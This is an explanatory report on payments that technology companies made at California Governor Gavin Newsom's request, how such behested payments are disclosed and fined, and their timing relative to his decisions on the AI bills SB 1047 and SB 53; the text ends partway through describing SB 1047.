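# Tech-company payments made at Gavin Newsom's request, and his decisions on AI bills

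## What is a behested payment, and what must a governor disclose about it?

Gavin Newsom, governor of California since 2019, has asked companies to give money to charities and public projects. California law calls these behested payments and requires the official who requested them to report them. Some of the companies that gave, including Meta, Apple and Amazon, had an interest in AI bills that Newsom signed or vetoed.

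The two bills that matter most here are SB 1047 and SB 53. On 29 September 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires transparency from developers of the most advanced models.

Behested payments are legal, and the state does not limit their size. It requires only a report, so what the public can learn about them depends on the details of the reporting law.

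### What counts as a behest

In ordinary English a behest is a command or an earnest request. The legal term covers a good deal more. The Fair Political Practices Commission, or FPPC, is the state agency that publishes the reports and enforces the rules. The FPPC's *Stipulation, Decision, and Order* (2026), a settlement in which Newsom admitted reporting some payments late, contains a plain list of the five ways in which a payment comes to be "made at the behest of" an official. The payor, meaning the party that gives the money, pays:

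- at the request, suggestion or direction of the official;
- in concert with the official;
- with the official's express consent, given beforehand;
- in cooperation, consultation or coordination with the official; or
- under the official's control.

Any one of these is enough, whether the official acts personally or through an agent such as a chief of staff.

It takes little for a payment to count as made at an official's "suggestion". Of the 36 payments in that settlement, 34 went to the California Fire Foundation, a charity for firefighters and fire victims. Newsom or his staff had suggested the charity to people who asked how to help after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. So an entry under Newsom's name does not prove that he called a company to ask for money. The company may have contacted his office first.

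But an official's involvement in a fundraiser does not always make the donations behested payments. *Behested Payment Issues*, by FPPC lawyers Bainbridge and Harrison (2020), describes an official who agreed to be the honoree at a charity's gala without knowing that the invitation would feature him. The FPPC advised that the resulting donations did not count. They generally would have counted if he had consented to the use of his name or photograph in the appeal.

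The money must also go mainly to a charitable, legislative or governmental purpose, and the official must not give full value in return. "Governmental" covers a wide range of uses. In *Behested Payments*, Bainbridge and O'Connor (2019) list an expert consultant and a careers conference among those that payors have funded, and add that officials commonly pay for inaugural events this way.

### Form 803, from request to publication

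An official must report behested payments once they total $5,000 from a single payor in a calendar year. According to the FPPC's *Behested Payment Reporting Fact Sheet* (2026), the report is due within 30 days of the payment that reaches the threshold. The official must also report every later payment from that payor that year, however small, within 30 days of the payment. The threshold applies to each payor separately, so if ten companies each gave $4,000 in a year at a governor's request, the governor would not have to report any of the payments.

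Take an invented case. In May the governor's chief of staff phones Larkspur Software, a company that builds AI models, and asks it to support a reading programme run by a charity called Valley Readers. Larkspur pays $40,000 on 1 June. The Governor's Office must have a completed Form 803, the state's behested payment report, by 1 July. In the 2026 version of the form, the FPPC's *Behested Payment Report* (2026), there are six parts to fill in:

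1. **The official.** The governor's name, agency and address, and a contact person.
2. **The payor.** Larkspur's name and address. If the money came through a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants), the official must also name the fund and the donor, as far as he can find out. A box in this part is for payors with a "proceeding" before the official's agency.
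3. **The payee.** The name and address of Valley Readers, which received the money, plus any role that the governor, his immediate family or his staff have there as founder, employee, decision-maker or board member, including honorary and advisory boards.
4. **The payment.** Its date and amount, and whether it was money or goods and services, which the official reports at fair market value. He also marks the purpose as legislative, governmental or charitable and describes it. If the charity has been slow to supply a date or an amount, he may enter an estimate and give the reason.
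5. **Amendments and comments.** An official who filed an estimate must correct it within 10 days of getting the true figure.
6. **Verification.** A signature under penalty of perjury.

The form has no field for when or how the governor made the request, or for bills the payor wants him to sign or veto.

The Governor's Office then has another 30 days, until 31 July, to forward a copy to the FPPC. FPPC staff enter the main details in an online search tool. The form itself is a public record that anyone can get on request, according to the FPPC's *Reporting Behested Payments*. A governor can skip the forwarding step by filing electronically with the FPPC, but this is optional, according to the FPPC's *Form 803* filing page. Under these rules, Larkspur's June payment could stay out of public view for two months.

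If Larkspur gave $500 to a food bank in October, again at the governor's request, the governor would have to report that too, because the company passed the $5,000 threshold in June. If a state senator had joined the governor in asking for the original $40,000, each of them would report the full $40,000, so anyone adding up payments across officials could count the same money twice.

Only the official has to file a Form 803, not Larkspur or Valley Readers. A governor who does not know what a payor gave is expected to find out.

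### Contributions, gifts and lobbying

Three other kinds of money pass between companies and politics in California, each under different rules. The contribution limit below is the 2026 figure reported by The Center Square, a news service. The gift limits are for 2021 and come from the memo *Reporting Behested Payments* (Bainbridge and Harrison, 2021).

| Kind of payment | Who receives it | Limit | Who reports it |
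|---|---|---|---|
| Behested payment | A charity, public project or other third party | None | The official, from $5,000 a year per payor |
| Campaign contribution | The candidate's campaign | $39,200 per election for a governor | The campaign |
| Gift | The official personally | $520 a year from one source; $10 a month from a lobbyist | The official, above $50 in 12 months |
| Lobbying expenditure | Lobbyists and others paid to influence state decisions | None | The company that spends it |

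A behested payment that benefits the official personally may also count as a gift, in which case the gift limit applies. In 2019 Lieutenant Governor Eleni Kounalakis reported $337,500 in behested payments to a nonprofit that paid for her inauguration and furnished her office. The California Republican Party complained that the payments were really contributions or gifts. The FPPC's enforcement staff found too little evidence to open an investigation, but Bainbridge and O'Connor conceded that it was unclear whether the office furniture benefited her personally.

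California does not cap even the largest behested payments. The legislature reasoned in 1997, in a passage Bainbridge and Harrison quote in their 2020 memo, that officeholders do charitable and governmental work that is neither campaigning nor private gain, and that outside money for this work should be disclosed but not limited. Rob Bonta, then a member of the state Assembly, told KQED in 2015 that he had helped raise money for an event that gave glasses to low-income children, and that he thought his constituents expected that of him. Kathay Feng of the watchdog group California Common Cause told the same reporters that a large donor can expect easier access than a constituent who gave nothing, even with no quid pro quo. The FPPC's lawyers also wrote in 2020 that payments to an official's favoured charities can be a form of "influence buying". I think the two positions are compatible, because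 a payment can help people in need and also earn the donor an official's goodwill.

State law lets a payor with business before the state give as freely as anyone else. Blue Shield of California, a health insurer, gave $20 million to Enterprise Community Partners at Newsom's request in 2020. The Center Square found that the insurer also spent about $1.5 million on lobbying in the 2019–2020 legislative session, and that Newsom awarded it a $15 million no-bid contract in 2021. None of these actions is unlawful in itself, and their order does not prove that the donation bought the contract. San Francisco, where Newsom was once mayor, has a ban that state law lacks. Since January 2022, city law has barred certain officials from soliciting behested payments from an "interested party", according to the San Francisco Ethics Commission's *Elected Official Behested Payments State Reporting Requirement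 (FPPC Form 803)*.

### Does a bill awaiting signature count as a "proceeding"?

State law requires one extra disclosure if the payor is a named party to a proceeding before the official's agency, or the subject of one. The official must tick the box in part 2 of the form and add a brief description. The box would almost certainly not be ticked for an AI company that gave while the governor had an AI bill on his desk.

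FPPC Regulation 18424 defines a "proceeding" as a decision on a contract, licence, permit or other entitlement, or a matter of "nongeneral legislation", according to the FPPC's *Behested Payment Reporting. Additional Information* (2021). The definition expressly excludes decisions on general legislation. The official must consider proceedings on the date of the payment and in the 12 months before it, but not later ones. A matter is "before" the agency if it is on the formal agenda, or if the official knows that it awaits a decision there that he can make or influence.

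A bill awaiting signature meets that last condition easily, since the governor knows about it and the decision is his. Everything turns on whether the bill is general. The state's test is in section 87102.6 of the Government Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* (2025). A bill is nongeneral only if both of these hold:

- it will foreseeably have a direct and significant financial impact on identifiable persons or pieces of property; and
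- it will not foreseeably affect the public at large, or any "significant segment" of it, in a similar way.

Here, an industry counts as the public generally, and any recognised subgroup of an industry counts as a significant segment. The impact can be "similar" even when some companies would pay far more than others. A bill that regulates every developer of large AI models therefore appears to affect the public generally, however much it would cost Meta.

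A determined lawyer could argue that SB 1047 and SB 53 were nongeneral. Both were aimed at the largest or most advanced models, which few companies build. The code treats a group as a significant segment when it has "more than a small number" of members, and a handful of AI developers may be too few, or may not yet be a recognised subgroup. A single nongeneral provision is also enough to make a whole bill nongeneral. Even then, the payor would have to be the named party or the subject of the decision, and it is hard to describe one company among several that a bill would regulate in that way.

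No source directly settles the point. The FPPC's regulation and fact sheet do not discuss a governor deciding whether to sign a bill, and the fact sheet's only example is a company seeking a county permit. But the drafting history supports the same reading as the text. Bainbridge and Harrison told the commissioners in October 2021 that the language was meant to exclude general legislation, after a request at a committee meeting that July for clearer wording on this point. An empty box beside a technology company is therefore not evidence that the company had no stake in a bill. The FPPC's online database omits the box anyway.

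### How the rules developed

California voters created the FPPC in 1974 by passing the Political Reform Act, the state's main law on political money and ethics. In 1996, according to the Assembly Committee on Elections' *SB 760* (2025), the FPPC widened its definition of a campaign contribution to include any payment made at a candidate's behest, whatever its purpose. One advice letter concluded that a legislator had accepted a campaign contribution by getting a third party to pay for flights and lodging for witnesses at a legislative hearing. The legislature responded with SB 124 of 1997, which excluded charitable, legislative and governmental payments from the definition but required officials to report those of $5,000 or more.

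In 2015, over the FPPC's objections, lawmakers narrowed the duty by ending reporting when an official asks a government agency to give public money to a private company. KQED reported that payments from such requests had made up more than half of the money disclosed that year. In 2021 the FPPC broadened the duty with four regulations. They added the "proceeding" disclosure, the questions about the official's ties to the payee, and the rules on donor-advised funds and estimates. They also clarified when a charity's appeal "features" an official.

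SB 760, in force since 1 January 2026, exempts payments that result from a public appeal on television, radio or a billboard, in an online post, or in most public speeches. Its author, Senator Ben Allen, represents Santa Monica, near the January 2025 Palisades Fire. He told The Center Square that lawyers had advised him not to mention charities helping there, and that this "just seemed insane to me". Under the old wording, if a senator praised the Red Cross on television and a viewer then gave it $5,000, the senator could have had to report the payment without knowing that the viewer existed. The committee's analysts doubted that a payment could influence an official who did not know about it.

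The exemption does not apply if the official, his immediate family or his staff hold a position at the receiving organisation, or if he learns of a specific payment within two years. A private call to a company is not a public appeal, so SB 760 does not change the Larkspur case.

A bigger change will come from AB 775, which Newsom approved on 30 September 2026 after it passed both houses without a vote against it, according to LegiScan's *CA AB775* (2026). The bill puts the definition of "proceeding", which still excludes general legislation, into statute and requires state officials to file electronically with the FPPC, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026). It also replaces the rolling 30-day deadline with one 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter. The bill sets no start date, but most California bills take effect on the 1 January after signing, according to GovBuddy's *SB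 760* (2025), which would mean 2027.

Officials will file directly with the FPPC instead of waiting for their agency to forward the report, so reports of some payments made late in a quarter will arrive sooner than the old rules required. Reports of payments made early in a quarter can take much longer. A report on a company's 1 July payment will not be due until 30 October, a month later in the year than 29 September, the date on which Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025.

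## What did technology companies give at Newsom's request?

Technology companies have given at least $37 million at Newsom's request since he became governor in 2019. Nearly all of it came in 2020 and 2021, years before Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and went mostly to pandemic relief. In 2025, the year of SB 53, technology companies gave $1.27 million to a fire charity at his suggestion. Meta made other payments that year, but the published figure combines payments requested by Newsom with those requested by legislators.

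### Newsom's total, and why the published figures differ

Newsom has reported more than $340 million in behested payments from donors of every kind since 2019, according to Herbets's investigation for The Center Square, *Newsom asked; donors gave $347 million*. Former governor Jerry Brown is second among California officials, with roughly $35 million by The Center Square's count.

Most of the gap between Newsom's total and Brown's comes from 2020. Newsom raised $226 million that year, up from $12.1 million in 2019 (Gutierrez and Moore, 2021, *Facebook, Google, Other Corporate Giants Flooded Newsom With Record $226 Million*, Los Angeles Times). Without 2020, his total would still be about three times Brown's.

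Herbets gives three totals for Newsom. The $347 million in the headline includes his years as lieutenant governor, from 2011 to 2019, when he reported a little over $5 million. "More than $340 million" and "more than $343 million" both cover his time as governor, and the first is probably the second rounded down. Adding $343 million and $5 million gives $348 million, slightly more than the headline total. One of the figures may come from an earlier download of the data.

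The total also grows as Newsom files more reports. *Behested Payments. Info You Didn't Know Existed*, a local post from SFV News Portal, gives a total of $331,831,628 for 2019 to 2025. The Daily Journal's *Is Jennifer Siebel Newsom becoming Gavin Newsom's political vulnerability?* (2026) says he had reported more than $6 million for 2026 by mid-June.

Errors in the FPPC's downloadable spreadsheet can distort totals calculated from it. The spreadsheet lists a $5 million payment from May 2024 as $5 billion, according to the notes to *California Behested Payment Data*, a cleaned copy of the records by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters. The FPPC's online search tool has the right amount.

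### The payments, company by company

The table lists payments that technology companies made at Newsom's request, according to the FPPC's two settlements with him, the Los Angeles Times or The Center Square. It leaves out phone companies, foundations and individual executives. A dash means the source does not give that detail.

| Payor | Payee | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (now Meta) | — | 2020 | $26.9 million | Gift cards for care workers; public health ads |
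| Google | Governor's Office | 9 April 2020 | $7,000,000 | Public health ads |
| Amazon | — | About 20 April 2020 | $499,900 | — |
| Microsoft | — | About 28 April 2020 | $229,750 | — |
| YouTube (owned by Google) | Governor's Office | 2020 | $500,000 | Public health ads |
| TikTok | Governor's Office | 2020 | $300,000 | Public health ads |
| Netflix | Governor's Office | 2020 | $227,000 | Public health ads |
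| Google | Governor's Office | January 2021 | $13,225 | COVID-19 health campaign |
| Facebook | Enterprise Community Partners | 2021 | $650,000 | Housing for homeless people |
| Uber | California Fire Foundation | 11 January 2025 | $20,000 | Wildfire relief |
| PayPal | California Fire Foundation | 15 January 2025 | $250,000 | Wildfire relief |
| DoorDash | California Fire Foundation | 15 January 2025 | $50,000 | Wildfire relief |
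| Uber Eats | California Fire Foundation | 17 January 2025 | $500,000 | Wildfire relief |
| Apple | California Fire Foundation | 6 February 2025 | $250,000 | Wildfire relief |
| Amazon | California Fire Foundation | 14 March 2025 | $200,000 | Wildfire relief |

The 2020 dates for Amazon's and Microsoft's payments are estimates based on a 2024 settlement in which Newsom admitted reporting 18 payments late. In the settlement, the FPPC listed the day each report was due, which is normally 30 days after the payment.

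### The pandemic payments

Payments made at Newsom's request totaled nearly $227 million in 2020, according to a January 2022 FPPC report cited in the AP's *Tech companies spend millions on California political gifts*. The FPPC counted $237.4 million that year for all state officials, including Newsom. Shirley Weber, then a member of the state Assembly, raised the second-largest amount, nearly $1.6 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom solicited millions in donations to fund California’s pandemic response*.

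The two largest recipients were Enterprise Community Partners, an affordable housing nonprofit, and the governor's office. Together they received $88 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big donors, bigger winners* (2021). Enterprise helped fund Project Homekey, a state programme that buys and renovates housing for homeless people. The governor's office used its share mainly for public health advertising, such as appeals to wear masks. Payments to a governor's own office qualify as behested payments because they serve a governmental purpose.

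Facebook gave more than any other donor. Most of its money bought gift cards for nursing-home workers, the AP reported, and some paid for health ads. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave another $3.7 million, which the table omits, for work that included opinion polling on public health and wildfire recovery. In 2021, Newsom asked Facebook for another $650,000, for Project Homekey.

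Google's $7 million was probably advertising rather than cash. The Press Democrat's *Facebook, Google among companies that donated millions to Gov. Newsom's coronavirus fight* described most of the early pandemic donations as ad credits and airtime, and listed Google as providing "$7 million worth". Unsold ad space costs Google far less than its list price, so the gift may have cost the company much less than $7 million. Google may also have contributed more that year. Sludge's *Newsom Called on the Companies Lobbying Him to Fund His Pandemic Response* (2021), which also drew on FPPC data, reported that Google agreed to give $10 million.

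Including phone companies would raise these figures considerably. T-Mobile alone made a payment of $12,264,000 in the spring of 2020, which is more than Google, Amazon and Microsoft gave combined, whichever count of Google's giving is used.

These companies had business with the state at the time, but it was unrelated to AI safety. Facebook was lobbying the Governor's Office on housing policy, according to Herbets. Days after Google's $7 million payment, the state gave Verily, a health company with the same parent, an expanded no-bid contract for coronavirus testing worth $13.1 million. The Governor's Office told Gutierrez and Moore that the donations and the contracts were not linked.

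### The run-up to the SB 1047 veto

The published evidence is thinnest for 2023 and 2024, the years that matter most for SB 1047. Neither the FPPC's settlements nor the reporting by CalMatters and The Center Square identifies a payment by Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI at Newsom's request in either year.

Companies that don't appear in these sources may still have made payments at Newsom's request. The settlements cover only payments that he reported late, CalMatters' analysis of technology spending was about 2025, and The Center Square concentrated on the largest donors. A $50,000 payment that Newsom reported on time could easily be absent from all three. The FPPC's *Form 803 (Behested Payments)* page describes a search tool that lets anyone look up a particular company's payments by name and year.

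By Herbets's count, Meta has given nearly $32 million at the request of all California officials. Its known payments for 2020, 2021 and 2025 total about $28.8 million, leaving at most about $3 million for all other years combined, including payments requested by legislators.

Some money with looser ties to the industry did arrive in 2024:

- The Waverley Street Foundation, which Laurene Powell Jobs, the widow of Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs, set up, gave $5 million to California Volunteers in May. CalMatters' notes do not name the official who requested it, but California Volunteers is part of the Governor's Office.
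- The Schmidt Family Foundation, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded with his wife Wendy, gave $50,000 to the Institute for Local Government on 25 November, eight weeks after the veto. The FPPC's 2026 settlement lists this one under Newsom's name.

Neither foundation is a technology company, and it would be a stretch to treat their gifts as Apple's or Google's.

### Fire relief in 2025

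All six 2025 payments in the table went to the California Fire Foundation, the charity that Newsom's office had suggested to people offering help. Newsom reported the payments in September 2025, months after the deadlines.

Technology companies were a minority of the donors. The 34 payments to the foundation in the FPPC's settlement add up to $5,534,253, and the six technology payments make up 23% of that. (The settlement gives that sum as the total for all 36 late payments, but the sum leaves out the two from 2024, which were $50,000 each.) The largest single donor was the Chuck Lorre Foundation, a television producer's charity, which gave $1 million. BlackRock, Lockheed Martin and the Anthem Blue Cross Foundation gave $500,000 each, as much as Uber Eats. A broader definition of technology would also include Verizon, AT&T and two Sony companies, which gave $307,100 between them.

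Only two of the six technology payments, Apple's and Amazon's, came from companies that develop their own large AI models. Those two payments total $450,000. Uber, DoorDash and PayPal use AI heavily but had much less at stake in a bill about the developers of the most advanced models.

The companies pledged much more for fire relief than they gave at Newsom's suggestion. Ahmed (2025) reports in *No, top tech companies didn’t refuse to give to Los Angeles*, a PolitiFact fact-check, that Amazon pledged $10 million and Uber $3 million in the first days of the fires. Amazon's $200,000 to the California Fire Foundation equals 2% of its pledge. Google pledged $15 million, and Meta, with Zuckerberg and Chan, pledged $4 million, but none of the 34 payments came from either company. The foundation also had many other donors, and by 12 March it had raised over $20 million (California Fire Foundation,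 2025), about four times what the donors in the settlement had given by then.

### Meta, Google and the legislators

The settlement's list is incomplete for 2025 because it omits payments that Newsom reported on time. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* fills part of the gap by counting 34 payments, totaling $1,245,000, that Meta made in 2025 at the request of Newsom and a bipartisan group of legislators.

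CalMatters does not break Meta's $1,245,000 total down by official, so Newsom's share could be almost any part of it, and the whole sum can't be attributed to his requests. Filtering the newsroom's cleaned data by official and payor would show his share. Meta's 34 payments are unrelated to the 34 fire payments, despite the matching number.

Richard Briffault, a law professor at Columbia University, told Herbets for The Center Square's investigation that nobody would object to Meta "making a $1 million contribution to wildfire relief". He seems to have been offering an example. Herbets does not list a payment of that size from Meta for the fires, so the $1 million should not be counted.

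Google gave nothing at Newsom's request in 2025, by CalMatters' count. Its only behested payment that year was $10,000 in June, made at the request of Wiener, the author of SB 53. In the same analysis, CalMatters covered lobbying by OpenAI and by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, but attributed no behested payments to either company.

Technology companies have also given money at the request of state legislators. These payments appear in the same FPPC database as Newsom's but are not part of his total. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, gave $95,000 in 2025 at the request of three Democrats and two Republicans. In 2014 Google gave $500,000 to Bring Me A Book, a literacy nonprofit, at the request of Rob Bonta, then a member of the Assembly, whose wife worked for the nonprofit.

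### The AI training partnerships, and 2026

In August 2025 Newsom announced partnerships with Google, Microsoft, Adobe and IBM to bring AI training to California's schools and colleges. Free training could count as a behested payment, depending on the partnerships' terms. In 2020 Newsom reported a behested payment for $250,000 of free consulting that McKinsey, a management consultancy, gave to the nonprofit California Forward.

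Newsom does not seem to have filed a Form 803 for Google's part. The only Google payment that CalMatters found for 2025 came two months before the announcement and at a different official's request. CalMatters does not say how many payments it found from Microsoft, Adobe or IBM, and none of the three appears in the FPPC's 2026 settlement, so it is unclear whether Newsom reported their training on time or not at all.

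The Daily Journal does not say which companies made the $6 million or more in 2026 payments that Newsom had reported by June. That figure is not strictly comparable with those for earlier years because of SB 760's exemption for public appeals.

### The California Partners Project

Newsom's wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, co-founded the California Partners Project, a nonprofit that promotes gender equity and children's wellbeing. The group works partly on how technology and media affect children, so a large gift from a technology company would attract particular interest.

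The group has received $4.28 million at Newsom's request, in 42 payments from 23 donors, according to The Center Square. The largest donor by far is the Federated Indians of Graton Rancheria, a tribe that operates a casino, which gave $1.8 million. Blue Shield also gave. Among the donors reporters have highlighted, the closest to a technology company is Silicon Valley Bank, which gave $100,000, according to Newsweek. The bank had many technology companies as customers and collapsed in 2023.

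The Center Square did not publish all 23 names, so the unpublished ones could include a technology company. Readers can check this quickly by filtering the FPPC's search tool by payee.

The Partners Project is a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation, a type of nonprofit that has more freedom than a charity to advocate. Its donors generally cannot deduct their gifts from tax. Siebel Newsom draws no salary from it, and as of June 2026 it did not list her as a board member, the Daily Journal reported. Several people close to Newsom have served on its board without pay.

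## Could the public see the payments before he decided?

The public had little time to see the 2025 fire-relief payments before Newsom signed SB 53. He reported all six technology companies' payments on 5 September 2025, roughly five to seven months late and 24 days before the signing. The pandemic payments had been public for years before he had a California AI bill to decide on. No published source identifies a payment by a technology company at his request in the months before he vetoed SB 1047, so it is unclear whether there were any for the public to see.

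Most of these dates come from the two settlements in which Newsom admitted late reporting, one from 2024 and one from 2026.

### The fire payments and SB 53

The 2026 case (FPPC No. 2025-01196) covers 36 reports that were filed between 64 and 229 days late, on payments that the FPPC valued at $5,534,253. The reports with the shortest and longest delays were for two 2024 payments unrelated to the fires. Newsom filed the other 34, all on payments to the California Fire Foundation, on the same day.

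Amazon paid the foundation $200,000 on 14 March 2025. The report was due on 13 April, but Newsom filed it 145 days late. If he had met the deadline and his office had taken the full 30 days to forward the report, the FPPC would have had it by 13 May, four and a half months before he signed SB 53. Amazon was the last of the six to pay, so the other five reports should have arrived sooner.

The two settlements include eight late reports on technology companies, leaving out phone companies as before:

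| Payor | Report due | Newsom filed it | Days late | Did the FPPC fine him for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 20 May 2020 | 29 July 2020 | 70 | No |
| Microsoft | 28 May 2020 | 29 July 2020 | 62 | No |
| Uber | 10 February 2025 | 5 September 2025 | 207 | No |
| PayPal | 14 February 2025 | 5 September 2025 | 203 | Yes |
| DoorDash | 14 February 2025 | 5 September 2025 | 203 | No |
| Uber Eats | 16 February 2025 | 5 September 2025 | 201 | Yes |
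| Apple | 8 March 2025 | 5 September 2025 | 181 | Yes |
| Amazon | 13 April 2025 | 5 September 2025 | 145 | Yes |

Even 24 days is a generous figure for how long the public had. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Government Code section 84224*, makes a report a public record once the official files it with his own agency. From 5 September, then, anyone could have asked the Governor's Office for the Amazon report, but only someone who already suspected that it existed would have thought to ask. The office had until 5 October to send the FPPC a copy, and by then Newsom had signed SB 53. (If he filed electronically with the FPPC, the wait would have been shorter. The settlement does not record how he filed.)

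It is also unclear when the entries went online. CalMatters warns users of its cleaned data that the FPPC's own download "seems delayed". The timing was slightly better for AB 1064, a bill to restrict minors' access to companion chatbots. The FPPC should have had the reports at least eight days before Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025.

Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic do not appear in the 36 late reports. The case therefore provides no evidence that Newsom delayed reporting payments from Meta or Google until after he signed SB 53. Those companies may still have made payments that he reported on time, which the case does not cover.

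### Reports around the SB 1047 veto

Only one payment in the two settlements was due to be reported before the SB 1047 veto but was reported after it. Schwab Charitable Funds gave $50,000 to the Institute for Local Government, a nonprofit within the League of California Cities, on 9 July 2024. The report was due on 8 August, seven weeks before the veto, but Newsom filed it on 25 March 2025. Schwab Charitable manages donor-advised funds, so the money probably came from a donor whose name is not in the settlement. Nothing in the settlement suggests that the donor was a technology company.

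The rules also allowed a company to make a payment at Newsom's request shortly before the veto without its name reaching the FPPC until afterwards. The report of a payment made on 1 August 2024, for example, was not due at the FPPC until 30 September, the day after Newsom vetoed the bill.

The 2024 case (FPPC No. 2021-00299) adds little information about SB 1047. It covers 18 late reports of payments made between 2019 and 2024. The FPPC later valued the payments at $14,420,910, although the amounts listed in its 2024 settlement add up to $14,369,910. T-Mobile paid $12,264,000, about 85% of either total.

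Two of the payers, Amazon and Microsoft, are technology companies by the narrower definition. Newsom reported their payments more than three years before Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047. The only 2024 payment on the list was $25,000 from the California Community Foundation, which Newsom reported that July, two months before the veto. The commission approved the fine on 21 November 2024, 53 days after the veto.

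### How the FPPC arrived at the fines

The FPPC can fine an official up to $5,000 per count, and its enforcement staff decide how many late reports to charge. In the 2024 case they started with 18 late reports and dropped those for payments of $25,000 or less, which left 12. They then dropped five for pandemic relief payments, including those from T-Mobile, Amazon and Microsoft, reasoning that Newsom had made his best efforts to comply during the lockdowns. The remaining seven counts covered $950,000 of the $14.4 million and brought fines of $1,500 each, or $10,500 in total. Newsom and his 2018 campaign committee owed another $2,500 for a separate campaign-reporting violation, so news reports sometimes give the total as $13,000.

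The commissioners approved this four to one, according to the FPPC's *Minutes of Hearing, Public Session* (2025). Commissioner Baker, who voted no, questioned whether a small payment always meant little public harm. She did not want to set a precedent that reports on payments of $25,000 or less would go uncharged.

James Lindsay, then chief of enforcement, told her that fines in similar cases generally reflected 1.5% of the money involved as well as $1,500 per count. That method would have produced a fine of more than $200,000 for Newsom. The legal maximum for 18 late reports was $90,000, so the staff abandoned the percentage.

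In the 2026 case they raised the cut-off to $50,000 because of the fire emergency, which left 18 of the 36 reports to charge. They also raised the rate to $1,750 per count because Newsom was a repeat offender. The fine came to $31,500, against a maximum of $90,000 for those 18 counts. The commission approved it on 18 June 2026, according to the FPPC's list of that month's decisions. Four of the counts, totaling $7,000, concern the technology companies PayPal, Uber Eats, Apple and Amazon.

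Under the old cut-off of $25,000, Newsom would have faced 26 counts and a fine of $45,500. Because the cut-off was raised, he was not charged over the two payments from 2024, which were $50,000 each. The reports for both payments were due before the fires began, so the emergency is a poor reason for leaving them out.

Lindsay's reason for abandoning the percentage does not apply in 2026 either. The 18 charged payments total $5,030,000, and 1.5% of that is about $75,000, within the maximum. The actual fine was about 0.6% of the total. I doubt a fine of this size would deter a governor who wanted to delay a report, though there is no evidence that Newsom wanted to.

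### Newsom's explanation

The 2026 settlement records several points in Newsom's favour. He filed all 36 reports before the enforcement staff contacted him and before the public discovered the payments. He cooperated with the investigation, the staff found no evidence that he meant to conceal anything, and none of the money was for his personal benefit. In the 2024 case, the staff had described his late filing as negligent.

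Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson for Newsom's office, said the 2026 case was a matter of late paperwork while staff were focused on the emergency and on helping survivors, according to *Political watchdog fines Newsom for failing to report $5.5M in solicited donations* (2026). This is a good explanation for a report due in February but a weaker one for September, because firefighters had fully contained the fires by 31 January and 20 of the 34 payments to the foundation came after that date. Newsom also signed an executive order extending some filing deadlines for Los Angeles officials during the emergency, but neither he nor the commission extended the deadline for state officials' behested payment reports.

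Newsom also argued that his office learned of two of the payments in the charges only after their reporting deadlines. The 2024 settlement contains the same argument in the same words. Even if this is true of both payments, it explains only two of the 18 counts in 2026. In 2024, his campaign blamed some of the delays on having to rely on third parties for information, according to the Associated Press' *California Gov. Newsom fined over delays in reporting charitable donations* (2024).

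Newsom's overall filing record is better than the two fines might suggest. He filed more than 1,100 behested payment reports between 2011 and late 2024, and the 54 late reports in the two cases equal about 5% of that total. Newsom considers this record a pattern of good faith. The FPPC's staff gave him credit for it, but they also saw evidence of a pattern of repeated violations, which they had not seen in 2024.

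*Criminal Probe of Newsom Expands; Feds Name Lurie's Wife in Subpoenas* (Ruskin, 2026) reports that Newsom disclosed a federal investigation in June 2026, which he said targeted him and his wife, and that by September investigators were seeking six years of records on his travel, funding and personal spending. The subpoenas also cover donors to the California State Protocol Foundation, a nonprofit that helps pay for governors' travel, as Big League Politics (2026) reported in *Federal Criminal Probe Into Gavin Newsom Expands as Investigators Follow the Money*. Prosecutors had announced no charges by mid-September, and no known source ties the investigation to technology companies' payments.

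### What the online database leaves out

The FPPC's online database omits the "proceeding" box, and staff do not post the form itself. Someone who looks up Amazon's $200,000 online therefore cannot tell whether Newsom ticked the box.

To find out, a reader has to get the full Form 803. The simplest way is to find the payment in the database and email the official, payor and date to the FPPC's public records address, which *Reporting Behested Payments* lists. The FPPC also keeps copies at its Sacramento office. The Governor's Office must provide its copy on request, which may be the only way to get a report that has not yet reached the FPPC. For the Schwab Charitable payment, the full form should name the donor behind the fund, unless the fund's sponsor withheld the name.

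Requests for the forms can take a while. The Center Square asked for those on payments by Blue Shield, the health insurer, and had not received them when it published its investigation. The FPPC's communications director did not respond to The Center Square's questions about why the agency collects the "proceeding" answer but leaves it out of the database. Senator Allen, who wrote SB 760, said he was surprised by the omission and thought the FPPC should publish the answer. Los Angeles, San Diego, San Jose, Sacramento and Long Beach already post their officials' full forms online.

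The FPPC's own researcher faced the same gap, so for *Summary of Data and Trends* (Smith 2024), staff went through printed forms in binders to count how often officials had disclosed a proceeding. They found 18 cases among 2,029 entries from state officials between February 2022 and September 2023. Six of the 18 were Newsom's, and none of those six involved a technology company. The payors were five Native American tribes and Kaiser Permanente, a healthcare company.

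Publishing the answer would help people looking for links between donations and state contracts. It would be much less useful to anyone studying the AI bills, because they almost certainly do not count as proceedings. The full forms are not always reliable either, since about 24% of the entries that used the disclosure fields added in 2021 appeared to contain at least one error.

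## How did reporters use the records, and do they show influence?

No known news report cited behested payments while an AI bill was awaiting Newsom's decision. CalMatters connected the two in March 2026, about six months after he signed SB 53. The payments also show no simple relationship to his decisions. He vetoed SB 1047 in a year when no large AI developer is known to have given at his request, and signed SB 53 in a year when at least two did.

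### The three bills and Newsom's reasons

SB 1047 would have applied to companies that spent $100 million or more on a model. They would have had to write safety plans to prevent catastrophes, submit them to the state attorney general, and be able to shut down models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill also would have required outside safety audits and clarified when a company was liable for harm. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed it, while Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, supported it.

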